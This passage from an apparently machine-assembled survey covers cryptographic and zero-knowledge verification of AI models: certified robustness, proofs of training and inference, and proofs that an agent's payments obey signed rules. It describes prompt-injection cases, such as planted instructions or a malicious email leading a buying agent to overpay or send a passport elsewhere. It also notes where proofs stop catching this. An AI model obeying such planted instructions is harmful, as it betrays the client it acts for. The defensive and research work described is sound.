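The two neurons' outputs cancel, so y is always 0.4. But CROWN bounds each neuron separately with straight lines. It replaces the first neuron with its lower line, x, and the second with its upper line, 0.5(x + 1), which proves only that y ≥ 0.5x − 0.1. At x = −1 this bound is −0.6, so CROWN cannot certify that y stays positive. In effect, the bound treats the first neuron as outputting −1 while the second outputs 0, although their outputs are always equal. A refined version, α-CROWN, can choose a better lower line, but even the best choice gives a lower bound of −0.1. Exact methods would certify that y is positive, but exact verification is NP-hard, and no known method is fast on all large networks.

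*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) introduced PANDA, which proves CROWN's results while keeping the weights hidden. The prover runs CROWN privately, commits to the weights and to every line and range it found, and proves that they are consistent with each other. Finding the lines can require a search, but checking them is easy. For a ReLU's upper line, the proof only has to show that the line equals the function at both ends of the range. In the toy example, 0.75(z + 1) matches the ReLU's values of 0 at z = −1 and 3 at z = 3.

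Some networks use smooth S-shaped functions instead of ReLU. Such a curve can rise above a line partway through a range even if it is below the line at both ends. The gap between the line and the curve is smallest either at an end or at a point where the two have the same slope. An S-shaped curve has at most two such points, so it is enough to check those and the two ends. Disclosing whether the equal-slope points fall inside the range would reveal something about the weights, so PANDA uses conditions that keep this hidden.

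Each proof covers one public input and all inputs within a set distance of it. For an image of a handwritten digit, the network must still score the right digit above a rival digit when every pixel changes by up to ε. The table gives results on a single processor core. Its last column shows the number of inputs, out of at most 100, that CROWN could certify.

| Task | Hidden layers | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size | Inputs certified |
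|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1 of 20 neurons | 23 s | 1.0 s | 3 MB | 97 |
| Handwritten digits | 3 of 1,024 | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB | 100 |
| Handwritten digits, S-shaped (tanh) | 3 of 1,024 | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB | 99 |
| Risk level of medical questions | 1 of 128 | 23 s | 0.8 s | 3 MB | 54 |
| Text by a robot or a person | 1 of 128 | 20 s | 0.8 s | 3 MB | 3 |
| Steering a lunar lander | 2 of 64 | 37 s | 1.5 s | 5 MB | 18 |

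The digit networks with three hidden layers have 2.9 million parameters. PANDA proved every claim that CROWN had certified, but CROWN certified only 3 of the 100 robot-detection inputs. The results do not show whether the network was fragile on the other 97 or CROWN's straight-line bounds were too loose. A model owner who fails to produce a certificate may therefore still have a robust model.

Zhong and colleagues also compared PANDA with FairProof. On FairProof's network, with layers of eight and two neurons, PANDA took 35 seconds and FairProof took 66, although FairProof's proof was about 200 times smaller and faster to check. On a digit network with 20 hidden neurons, FairProof failed on all five inputs. Four runs had not finished after more than an hour, and one used up 512 GiB of memory.

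For the ReLU network with 2.9 million parameters, an auditor who held the weights could run CROWN in 0.44 seconds, about 20 times faster than she could check the proof. The published code is not yet zero-knowledge. Zhong and colleagues expect the missing protection to increase proving time by only a small constant factor.

Rounding causes a more serious gap. PANDA works with whole numbers, and nobody has proved that its rounded lines remain valid limits, even for the rounded network. In the tests on digits, its limits differed from CROWN's by up to 6.3%. If a network passes by less than the rounding error, a valid proof could certify something false. Azkaban, another system from 2026, tracks the rounding so this cannot happen, but according to Zhong and colleagues, it is slower and its proofs are much larger.

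For the buying agent, the region would have to contain every conversation a seller might start. PANDA handles only plain feed-forward networks and small regions around one input, so it cannot yet certify a language model's behaviour across all conversations.

### Certifying the outcome of training

A developer may claim that training made a model good at medicine or taught it to refuse dangerous requests. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, certify the result of training and ignore how the developer achieved it. Their protocol has three steps:

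1. The auditor chooses a way to score the model and an acceptable range. The developer commits to the weights.
2. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
3. The developer runs the committed model on them and proves its score.

The order matters because the developer cannot tune the weights to texts it has not seen. This improves on a published test set, but each text can be used only once, because the developer could train its next model on texts it has already seen.

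The usual score is the loss, which measures how much probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n.

Liang and colleagues cite a published experiment in which further training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. The average probability it gave the right token rose from about 27% to about 37%. The same training raised its loss on its original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63, which lowered that probability from about 30% to 20%. An auditor who tested only biomedical text would certify the improvement without detecting that the model had become worse on its original kind of text.

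An auditor can also use other scores, such as the difference in loss between texts about two groups, or the probability that the model refuses a harmful request. An unusually low loss on one text suggests that the model memorised it during training.

Despite its name, the system certifies only that a model has a property on a list of test cases, not where the weights came from. A company that had copied a competitor's model would pass as easily as the company that trained it.

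Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds on one A100 GPU for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for 13 billion parameters. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. The developer must also commit to the weights once, which takes 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models. The proving times are sums of separate measurements of each type of operation on made-up numbers, not timings of complete proofs about real models.

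Each figure is for one text of 512 tokens, or about 380 words, which is very little evidence for judging a model. At the same speed, testing a smaller model on 1,000 such texts would take 11 to 16 hours.

### Proving each training step

A full proof of training has to cover every training step. In each step, the model processes some data, a backward pass computes how each weight contributed to the error, and an optimiser adjusts the weights. Training is also long, it often involves random choices, and each step depends on the one before.

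Garg and colleagues gave the first practical zero-knowledge proofs of training in 2023, for logistic regression. Kaizen, from 2024, covers deep networks, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* credits it with better ways to combine the proofs of many training steps. In ZKAudit, the developer first proves that the committed weights came from training on the committed data, and auditors can later ask for the result of any function of the hidden data and weights. Confidential-DPproof shows that training followed a procedure that limits what the model can reveal about any one person in the data.

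The table gives costs as Liang and colleagues report them.

| System | What it proves | Model | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Training | Logistic regression, 1,000 parameters | 600 s, plus 3,690 s to commit | 30 s | 350 MB |
| Kaizen | Training, cost per step | VGG-11, 10.1 million | 882 s, plus 218 s to commit | 0.13 s | 1.63 MB |
| ZKAudit | Training, cost per step | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million | 328 s | 0.006 s | 9 kB |
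| Confidential-DPproof | Privacy-limited training | Logistic regression, 41,000 | 100 hours | 100 hours, live | None |
| zkLLMPoT | Score on 512 tokens | OPT, 1.3 billion | 59 s, plus 175 s to commit | 0.43 s | 17 MiB |
| zkLLMPoT | Score on 512 tokens | DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion | 41 s, plus 171 s to commit | 0.41 s | 17 MiB |

Liang and colleagues conclude that zkLLMPoT is the more efficient way to certify a training outcome. It is certainly faster, but it proves an easier claim. At Kaizen's speed, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take 102 days, and the proof would tie the model to its data. zkLLMPoT's proving time does not depend on the number of steps because its proof does not include the training steps.

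Fine-tuning is easier to prove than full training. VeriLoRA proves one step of LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that proving a step for a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 250 seconds on an A100.

### Why these models are smaller

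FlashProve proves inference for a model with 400 billion parameters, more than 8,000 times as many as the largest model in FairZK's tests, about 40,000 times as many as in Kaizen's and 140,000 times as many as in PANDA's. Hardware explains part of the gap. FlashProve used an H100 GPU, while FairZK ran on one laptop core and PANDA on one server core. The rest of the gap has a different cause for each kind of proof.

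A proof of inference covers one input's pass through the network, so each weight is used in one multiplication per token. FlashProve also skips the 96% of weights that its model does not use for a given token. zkLLMPoT does almost the same work as a proof of inference and adds a final score, which explains how it reaches 13 billion parameters.

CROWN computes linear bounds that hold for a whole region of inputs. For each layer, it works backwards through all the earlier layers, multiplying matrices together. In a network with m layers of n neurons, this takes on the order of m²n³ multiplications, about mn times as many as the mn² needed for one inference. That factor is about 4,000 for four layers of 1,024 neurons and would be about 130,000 for 32 layers of 4,096. The bounds also tend to become looser with depth, so even if a proof for a very large network were feasible, it might not certify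 anything.

The computation FairZK requires grows about as fast as the computation for a single inference, and a GPU version could probably handle much larger models. FairZK's main obstacle is its loose bounds, which already exceed 1 for logistic regression.

Proving a training run takes much more computation than proving a single forward pass, because each training step also includes a backward pass and an update, and a large run has millions of steps.

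### A proposal for frontier training runs

Governments use the amount of computation in a training run to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but regulators rely on developers to report their own totals. An earlier estimate put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs for such runs at about 500,000 times the computation used in training. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a design that they expect to have an overhead of only 2% to 10%.

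Most of the saving comes from proving a random sample of the run instead of all of it:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a single hash that fixes the model's design, the dataset and the starting weights, along with any promises about the run.
2. During training, the developer publishes hashes of intermediate results at every step. A device that the auditor controls separately hashes the traffic between the machines.
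3. The auditor picks steps at random. The developer runs them again and proves that randomly chosen entries match both the published hashes and the declared procedure.

Without the auditor's device, a developer could invent a consistent record of a run that never happened. The proofs would also check the floating-point arithmetic the GPUs performed, so they would not need a surrogate model.

For a promise about total computation, each step's proof includes a running total and shows that it is still below the declared maximum. A developer that exceeded the maximum could no longer produce valid proofs. The proofs cover the declared run on the monitored machines, but not a second run elsewhere.

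For a promise about data, the auditor opens a random sample of the dataset and the proof runs a public classifier on it, for example one that flags instructions for making weapons. The flagged share of the sample then gives a limit for the whole dataset. By Hoeffding's inequality, the statistical bound that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues name, a sample of n documents understates the true share by more than t with probability at most

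exp(−2nt²).

For a one-in-a-million chance of error, the sample needs about 69,000 documents when t = 1% and 6.9 million when t = 0.1%. Such a filter could show that a dataset contains little of the flagged material, but the sample would almost certainly miss a handful of dangerous documents among billions.

The step proofs can also miss rare errors because they check only a sample of entries. With 4,605 random entries, the auditor has only about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing an error that affects 1% of all entries, but a 63% chance of missing one that affects 0.01%.

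The overhead estimate is for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, with a training budget of $100 million. Hashing adds 0.5% to 1.5%. The rest comes from forcing the GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order, so that the developer can repeat a step exactly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this adds 1.6% to 8.2%, based on a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. The overhead could be higher for a frontier run. Making the backward pass of attention repeatable slows that operation by 23% to 82%, with larger slowdowns for longer text. The estimate also excludes the common practice of splitting a layer across several GPUs. The existing settings that make this repeatable reduce the bandwidth between the GPUs by 64% to 89%.

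These percentages do not include making the proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one full training step needs 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints, the elementary equations that a proof must satisfy, and assume that 1,024 GPUs can prove 10⁹ of them a second. Proving one step would then occupy all of those GPUs for about seven hours and cost about $22,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. If a developer broke the rules in 1% of steps, the auditor would need to check 459 steps for a 99% chance of catching a violation, which would cost about $10 million. A proof for a single layer would take three and a half minutes but would miss violations elsewhere in the step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a mix of larger and smaller challenges to cost a fraction of a percent of the training budget.

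Nobody has built the system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured some of the slowdown from repeatable arithmetic and hashing, but their figures for a frontier model are targets. They list 13 open problems and estimate that a working prototype would take about three years. The riskiest problem is the backward pass, which nobody has yet proved in floating-point arithmetic for a complete language model. The first goal is a model with one million parameters, and they say a fundamental obstacle at that scale would force them to redesign the protocol. The design also does not cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or runs spread over several data centers, all of which are increasingly common at the frontier.

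## Prototypes that prove an agent's action obeys a rule

Nobody can yet certify how a large language model will behave in every conversation, and generating a proof for a single reply takes about a minute on a data-center GPU. Most prototypes for AI agents therefore leave the model out of the proof and use rule proofs, which show only that an action satisfies a written rule. For example, a proof that €9,400 is within the client's limit remains valid even if a planted instruction has tricked the agent.

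### From a spending limit to equations

The public data is again the price p and the client's signed commitment k to her limit L. The operator also knows L and the random number r used in k. To make a proof, it has to express the rule "p is at most L" as constraints:

1. k = Com(L, r), so L is the limit that the client signed.
2. d = L − p.
3. b(1 − b) = 0 for each of 32 secret numbers b₀ to b₃₁, which forces each of them to be 0 or 1.
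4. b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … + 2³¹b₃₁ = d.

If L is 10,000 and p is 9,400, then d is 600, or 512 + 64 + 16 + 8. The prover sets the four matching b's to 1 and the rest to 0. If p were 10,400, d would be −400, which wraps around to a number with more than 70 decimal digits. That is too large to write in 32 binary digits, so no choice of b's would satisfy the last equation.

The last two constraints make up the range proof. Gopalakrishna built range proofs in two ways. The first commits to each binary digit separately and uses the same kind of either-or proof as the seller with the secret price. For 32 digits, it took 749 milliseconds on one processor core to make a 28.3 kB proof. The second uses Bulletproofs, whose proofs grow by only 64 bytes when the number of digits doubles. It took 6.2 milliseconds to make a 608-byte proof. Part of the difference in speed is because the first was written in Python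 and the second in Rust.

The centrifuge needs only one range proof because the price is public. In Gopalakrishna's trading firm, the amount is secret and the cap is public. A dishonest trader could commit to a negative amount, and the cap minus that amount would still be positive. The system therefore also needs a range proof for the amount itself, which should roughly double the 6.2 milliseconds.

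*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) moves the check of the client's signature inside the proof. The agent proves that it holds a mandate signed by the client and that the price is within the mandate's limit, without revealing the mandate's other terms. A program on a blockchain checks the proof before releasing the money. The security analysis is qualitative and includes no measurements.

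A payment service that already has the limit doesn't need a proof, because it can compare the payment amount with the limit. *AESP* (2026) describes a wallet that runs eight ordinary checks before each payment, including a limit per transaction and a total budget, and requires the owner's approval for any payment that fails one.

### Tying the proof to one purchase

A proof that shows only that some price is within some limit could be attached to any order. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* sets out the public values that the statement being proved should include, and describes a prototype that includes some of them.

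| Public value | What could happen without it | In the prototype? |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the agent's secret key | Another agent uses the proof as its own | Yes |
| Hash of the request | The operator attaches the proof to a different purchase | Partly, as one hash of the agent's plan |
| Policy version | An old proof passes under a new, stricter policy | No, the prototype has one fixed policy |
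| Hash of the circumstances, such as the session | The agent uses a permission in a situation it was not meant for | No |
| Nonce (a number used once) and time | The agent gets the same purchase approved twice | Yes, with a check outside the proof |

The verifier uses these values when checking the proof, so changing one of them makes the proof fail. Gopalakrishna gets the same effect by including such values in the Fiat–Shamir hash. The seller can compute the request hash himself, but he and the operator must write the order in exactly the same format, because "€9,400" and "9400.00 EUR" have different hashes.

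A proof cannot show that its nonce is new, so the gateway, the program that checks proofs before passing requests on, has to keep a list of used nonces and refuse repeats. Signed permissions have the same weakness. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) examines Google's AP2, a protocol in which users sign mandates for their agents' payments, and finds gaps when agents retry requests or run several at once. For example, if the connection drops just after the seller receives the centrifuge order, the agent may send it again, and the client's signature is still valid. The paper proposes nonces that expire quickly and work only once.

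Even with a new nonce each time, the operator could place ten orders at €9,400, each within the limit. The client can prevent this by signing a separate commitment for each order, or the rule can limit her total spending.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) enforces total budgets, but without zero knowledge. In its example, a family hires a travel agency's agent, which may commit at most €2,000 and may send a passport only to the consulate. The agent runs inside a sandbox and, before each tool call, must supply a computer-checkable proof that the contract will still hold after the call and any fees. If a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport elsewhere, the agent cannot prove that the contract allows it, so the sandbox blocks the call without needing to detect the attack.

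Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's terms hold for every agent, including a malicious one. The guarantee depends on the sandbox and on formal descriptions of what each tool does. If the booking tool's description left out a fee, the agent could prove that a booking was within budget and still overspend.

### What a compiled policy establishes

Most policies contain more than one condition. Gabbay gives a general translation from logic to polynomials, in which zero means true and any positive number means false:

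- "x equals y" becomes (x − y)².
- "And" becomes addition, because non-negative numbers add up to zero only if all of them are zero.
- "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero if any factor is.
- A range check gives 0 if the number is in range and 1 if it is not.

Suppose the client also allows only two suppliers, numbers 3 and 7. If s is the supplier's number, the policy becomes

(0 if the price is within the limit, otherwise 1) + (s − 3)² × (s − 7)².

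An order for €9,400 from supplier 7 gives 0 + 16 × 0 = 0, so it passes. The same order from supplier 5 gives 0 + 4 × 4 = 16, so it fails.

This works for ordinary whole numbers, but in modular arithmetic two positive terms can add up to zero. For instance, 2 + 5 leaves no remainder when divided by 7. A practical compiler has to prevent this, for example by using a proof system built for whole numbers, such as Zinc, which Gabbay mentions.

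Gabbay's certificate contains the proof and identifies the action, the policy, the compiler version and the proof system's settings. A valid certificate shows that the action satisfies the compiled policy, but not that the policy was wise or the compiler free of bugs. If a compiler dropped the supplier term from the formula above, the certificates would be valid for orders from any supplier. Gabbay has not yet published benchmarks.

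Some rules cannot be compiled this way, such as Gopalakrishna's example that a message must be appropriate for a client. In the travel contract, both sides agree in advance on a model and a prompt for rating hotels, and they accept the model's rating as the truth. Gopalakrishna also describes NiyamAI, a system from August 2026 that allows a tool call only with a proof that a separate judge model ran correctly. This proof of inference would be valid even if the judge made a poor decision.

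### Measured and simulated results

*The Aegis Protocol* (Adapala and Alugubelly, 2025) combines policy proofs with digital identities and encryption for networks of agents. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) covers agents that use tools, and describes one proof about an agent's certificate and another about its replies.

| Prototype | What the proof shows | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size | Who or what else needs trust |
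|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapala and Alugubelly | An action satisfies a policy | 2.79 s (simulated) | – | – | The compiled policy |
| Zhou, certificate | Hidden details of a certificate meet a condition | 14.7 ms | 13.8 ms | – | Issuer of the certificate |
| Zhou, reply | A reply resembles a second run | 174–750 ms | 1.3 ms | – | Service that runs the model again |
| *Cryptographically verifiable authorization* | A plan satisfies a fixed policy | 352 ms | 309 ms | 805 bytes | Key setup and gateway |
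| Gopalakrishna | A hidden number is within a range | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms | 608 bytes | Gateway, rule-setting team and source of the number |

The 2.79-second proving time for Aegis is an assumption. Adapala and Alugubelly had trouble building a cryptographic library into their system, so they simulated a network of 1,000 agents and drew each proving time from a distribution whose median they set to about 2.79 seconds. None of the 20,000 simulated attacks succeeded, but the attackers never changed tactics, and the attacks didn't test any real proofs.

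In Aegis's example policy, an agent's clearance level must be at least as high as the classification of the data it handles. Both numbers are public inputs, so a verifier could compare them without a proof. Aegis protects messages with post-quantum cryptography, but its policy proofs rely on discrete logarithms, so a large quantum computer could forge them.

The authorisation prototype did run real proofs, on a desktop computer. Its times include starting the software, which probably accounts for most of the 309 milliseconds, since Zhou checked a proof of the same type, Groth16, in 1.3 milliseconds. Groth16 also needs a trusted setup, in which someone generates the system's keys from secret random numbers and must then destroy those numbers, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs.

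The prototype's circuit, the full list of constraints that its proofs must satisfy, is supposed to check that the plan's SHA-256 hash matches the public request hash. But the circuit has only 531 constraints, and computing SHA-256 inside a proof normally takes more than 20,000, so the prototype probably computes the hash outside the proof. If so, the proof is tied to a particular hash but does not show that the plan with that hash satisfies the policy.

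Gopalakrishna's gateway needs no trusted setup. A separate team signs the rules, so a compromised agent cannot register a looser cap and then comply with it. The gateway rejected altered proofs, proofs reused for another order, and 2,000 random forgeries. Gopalakrishna calls the forgery test a sanity check, because random guesses would probably fail even against a system with a subtle flaw. Outsiders can still see when agents request proofs, so they can tell from a burst of cap checks that the firm is trading.

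Agents can acquire new tools while they run, a risk that a spending rule does not cover. Zhou's certificates address this risk by including a hash of the agent's full list of tools, and the agent loses access if the list changes. An agent can also prove that its certificate meets a condition, such as a minimum trust level, without revealing which tools it has.

Zhou's second proof helps an auditor check whether the declared model wrote a reply. A service runs the model again on the same input. The proof shows that the share of matching characters in the two replies reaches a threshold, without revealing either reply. Only the chosen auditor can check the proof, so it would not help in court. The circuit does not check where the two texts came from, so a dishonest service could supply the same text twice.

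The comparison is also poor at detecting a changed price. Changing €9,400 to €9,900 in a 1,000-character email alters one character, so 99.9% still match. The threshold cannot be strict enough to catch this, because honest runs vary too much. In Zhou's tests, repeated runs of the same model matched 98.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 16.9% for Kimi K2.5.

### A valid proof about a false number

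Suppose the buying agent tells the seller that another supplier has quoted €9,200. The operator doesn't want to name the supplier, so it commits to the number 9,200 and proves that the committed number is below 9,400. The proof is valid even if the operator made the quote up, because nothing in it connects the number to a real quote. Gopalakrishna considers this a more serious limitation than the amount of computation the proofs require.

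The client's spending limit avoids the problem because she sets it herself, and her signature confirms it. Facts such as delivery costs or exchange rates need another source.

If the rival supplier signs its quote, the operator can prove that it holds a quote of €9,200 from a supplier on an agreed list, without revealing which one. Without a signature, the seller would have to check the quote with the supplier himself, so he would have to know its name. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove more generally that no zero-knowledge method works for every claim whose truth depends on an outside source that does not sign its answers, even if the verifier can take much longer than the original computation.

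The argument can be illustrated with a company that claims to have a secret molecule that passes m laboratory tests. The possible results form a table with 2ᵐ rows, one for each possible molecule, and m columns, one for each test. Each entry is a random bit, where 0 means a pass. The company claims to know a row that is all zeros. For large m, there is about a 37% chance that no such row exists.

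Suppose no molecule passes every test. A cheating company can pick any row, invent results in which that molecule passes them all, and run the honest prover's program on those results. The program then sends exactly the messages that an honest company would send if the results were real. The verifier can detect the fraud only by checking an entry in that row, and to do so he has to name the molecule. If he can do that, he will also learn an honest company's secret.

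Signatures remove this obstacle. Chiesa and colleagues prove that if the source signs each answer, a zero-knowledge proof is possible for every computation of this kind, assuming only that secure hash functions exist. The laboratory still learns what the molecule is, and the verifier has to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results and keep its key safe. Similarly, a friendly supplier could sign a low quote that it never intended to honour.

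Most websites do not sign the data they provide. *πCreds* (2026) describes two kinds of system that can show which website data came from without changing the site. One kind, starting with Town Crier, fetches the data inside trusted hardware. The other, starting with DECO, relies on cryptography alone, and several versions are already in production. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) combines the two proofs an agent would need, one that the data came from a certain server and one that the agent's program processed it correctly.

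TLS, the encryption that websites use, is not enough for an agent to prove what a server sent. Both ends of a connection normally hold the same session key, so a dishonest agent could write a false reply and authenticate it as if the server had sent it. Systems such as DECO prevent this through a joint computation with the verifier. The proof still shows only what the server sent, which may be inaccurate, such as an out-of-date price on a supplier's website.

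Gopalakrishna suggests placing the prover next to the database that holds the true value, or having the database sign the value before the agent receives it. For a verifier who cannot see how the firm set up its systems, Gopalakrishna also combines the proof with trusted hardware. The hardware signs a statement that includes the commitment, and the proof includes a hash of that statement, so nobody can replace either one. Gopalakrishna has so far tested this only with a stand-in for the hardware, whose signing key anyone can work out.

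Real hardware would show which program made the commitment, but not what data the program received. The program would need its own encrypted connection to the database so that the computer's owner could not alter the data on the way.

When one agent's output is another's input, Zhou has the sender sign its messages, so the receiver cannot later lie about what it received. But if a research agent invents the €9,200 quote and signs its message, the buying agent can honestly prove that the false quote is below €9,400.

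### Two proofs for the same purchase

The table compares a rule proof with a proof of inference for the centrifuge offer. The rule proof figures are for Gopalakrishna's range proof, and the inference figures are for FlashProve running a single request. The two sets of figures come from different hardware.

| | Rule proof | Proof of inference |
|---|---|---|
| What it shows | The price is within the client's signed limit | The committed model produced the offer |
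| Proving time | 6.2 ms on one processor core | 59 s on a GPU |
| Proof size | 608 bytes | 18.8 MB |
| Checking time | 1 ms | 21 s |
| A planted instruction makes the agent offer €12,000 | No valid proof | Valid proof |
| The operator uses a cheaper model | Valid proof | No valid proof |

The seller needs only the rule proof, but the client might also need a proof of inference. Suppose she pays extra for the operator's best model because it bargains well. If the operator used a simple script that offered €9,990 to the first seller it found, the rule proof would still be valid. Requiring a proof of inference would reveal the substitution. Both proofs would also be necessary if the rule mentioned the model, for example if only an audited model could approve purchases above €5,000.

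The two proofs have to refer to the same purchase. The price in the rule proof must be the price in the model's output, and the commitment to the client's limit must be the same in both proofs. Otherwise the operator could give the model a limit of €20,000 and prove separately that the price was within the limit the client signed.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) points out that a manipulated agent may still comply with a narrow rule. If hidden text on a seller's website led the real model to pay €9,900 for a centrifuge worth €6,000, both proofs would be valid. The client could add a rule capping the price at 10% above an independent valuation, but she would then need a valuer whose signature she trusts.

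## Use and planned use outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, no major AI provider appears to send its customers zero-knowledge proofs with a model's replies. A client who hired the buying agent today could ask for a log or a hardware certificate, but probably not for a proof that a frontier model wrote the €9,400 offer. Some companies verify inference on their own servers with other methods, and one startup has announced a commercial prover. Most of what is known about these systems comes from the companies.

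### Anthropic's check on its own servers

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets dated safety goals. In April 2026 the company committed to building a prototype of "provable inference" by 30 September. The goal, now archived in Anthropic's *Previous goals*, addresses the risk that skilled attackers might break in and modify a model after training, to sabotage the company's work or make the model serve their own ends. Such an attack would be harder to hide if Anthropic could reliably verify that the model's outputs came from a particular set of weights.

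In October, Anthropic reported that it had met the goal. It said the prototype runs on the systems that answer real requests and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic and, through the signatures, found one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". Anthropic did not explain in the update how the prototype works, what share of requests it covers or what the glitch was.

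A signature alone is weaker than a proof of inference. It no longer matches if someone changes €9,400 to €9,900 after the server signs the message, but it is still valid if an attacker has replaced the weights on the server and the server signs the wrong model's output. The prototype has to detect that replacement too.

Anthropic may do so without zero-knowledge proofs. It holds its own weights, so it can re-run a sample of requests on a separate machine, which takes far less computation than proving them. It now calls the project "inference verification" because it thinks the old name suggested a narrower approach than it needs. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the report of a May meeting on verifying AI development, describes a prototype Roy Rinberg presented there that re-runs the model and handles rounding differences. Rinberg is also one of FlashProve's developers.

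Anthropic released FlashProve two weeks after the October update. FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens would exclude many real requests, so the production check probably works differently. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic describing the release as "intermediate progress". According to *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy FlashProve.

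An internal check does not help a customer who doubts the provider itself. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses a 2026 case in which Anthropic intervened in how its Fable model handled requests about developing frontier language models, without making the intervention visible to users. Anthropic changed this after a public outcry. When a classifier flags such a request, another model, Opus 4.8, now answers it, and the user can see the switch. A proof of inference would expose a hidden change of model, but it would expose a hidden instruction only if the statement being proved also fixed the whole prompt. Otherwise the proof would still be valid, because the committed weights would have produced the reply.

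### Attestable's announcement

Attestable, a startup, announced its prover on 11 August 2026 along with a $20 million seed round. In its launch post, the company said that people had considered practical zero-knowledge proofs impossible and that it had solved the problem. noze compared this with Attestable's more cautious technical post, which describes the benchmarks as alpha results.

The company tested Google's Gemma 4 31B on one H100. It reports proving 53 tokens a second for a single text of about 16,000 tokens, or roughly five minutes per proof. The proofs are between 4 and 8 MiB, and checking one takes 0.16 to 0.65 seconds. The speed is plausible, since Solberg's Sable proves about 41 tokens a second for a text of the same length and a model of similar size, though it ran on a different GPU and its proofs are not zero-knowledge.

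The context limit is one sixteenth of Gemma 4's normal limit. Attestable also proves only some steps in floating-point arithmetic and converts all matrix products to whole numbers, so the surrogate and the served model may still disagree.

Outsiders cannot yet judge the security. As of 12 August, noze had found no published name for the proof system, no analysis of its soundness and no software that a third party could use to repeat the tests. The company puts the system's security level at 100 bits, which is below ZKProof's recommendation. The launch shows that investors expect a market for such proofs, but it is not evidence that anyone uses them.

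### Hardware certificates and logs

Providers already sell inference on trusted hardware. The client's software checks the machine's certificate before sending the prompt and can refuse to send it if the certificate is wrong. noze describes a similar rule inside Google's Private AI Compute, where a machine receives its credentials only after passing such a check.

Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, estimates that providers that use trusted hardware carry at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens a day that pass through OpenRouter, which routes requests to many AI providers. OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference, which uses this kind of hardware.

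Miller also describes a campaign in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs only on trusted hardware. A secret can leak before it reaches the protected machine, so the disconnection alone does not show that the hardware failed. But a client who relies on a certificate needs to know which parts of the prompt's route it covers.

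Many customers have only a log to show an auditor. Amazon's Bedrock service, which hosts models for businesses, does not log requests by default. A customer who turns logging on can show that a request took place and what the reply was, but noze points out that the customer cannot show which weights produced it.

### Blockchains and agent marketplaces

A blockchain contract is a program that all the computers in a network run, so running a large neural network inside a contract is far too expensive. The contract can instead check a short proof and release a payment only if the proof is valid. Whoever submits the proof pays a fee for the check.

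A proof has to be small for a smart contract to check it on a blockchain. The 805-byte proof from the authorisation prototype would fit easily, but FlashProve's 18.8 MB proof is many times the size of a typical block on Ethereum, the largest blockchain for such contracts. A developer could use recursion to shrink such a proof, but this would take extra computation.

There appear to be no documented cases, with figures for model size, number of proofs and money at stake, of a live contract or agent registry that accepts zkML proofs. Acharya's payment design includes a contract that checks a proof, but no measurements. Developers have also looked for methods that need less computation. Pal and colleagues, who work at the blockchain company Ritual, turned to private inference because they considered zero-knowledge proofs too slow for large models. Since April 2026, Gensyn, a network for machine-learning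 work, has used a system in which several machines run the same job and a referee settles any disagreement. This adds almost no proving work, but requires at least one of the machines to be honest.

*Space and Time Launches AI Data Verification Platform* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes a service, launched in November, that lets AI agents verify calculations on a company's private records without seeing them. It proves that database queries ran correctly, rather than proving model outputs. For example, a lender's agent might ask for a borrower's total sales last year and receive the total with a proof. As with Gopalakrishna's suggestion of placing the prover next to the database, the borrower's agent could not invent a total, but the borrower could still enter false sales.

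A British research centre plans to work on a problem much like the centrifuge purchase. Kleppmann (2026), in *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)*, imagines a manufacturer's agent looking for a supplier among strangers, some of whom may be frauds. Today the manufacturer might fly someone out to inspect the factory. Kleppmann hopes the supplier could instead prove that it made its products using a certain process, without revealing commercial secrets. The centre has £2.4 million from ARIA, a British public funding agency, and involves the University of Cambridge, two other research organisations and a startup. Kleppmann calls the idea a hypothesis and acknowledges the objection that cryptography proves relationships between numbers, not facts about factories.

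### Auditors, regulators and treaties

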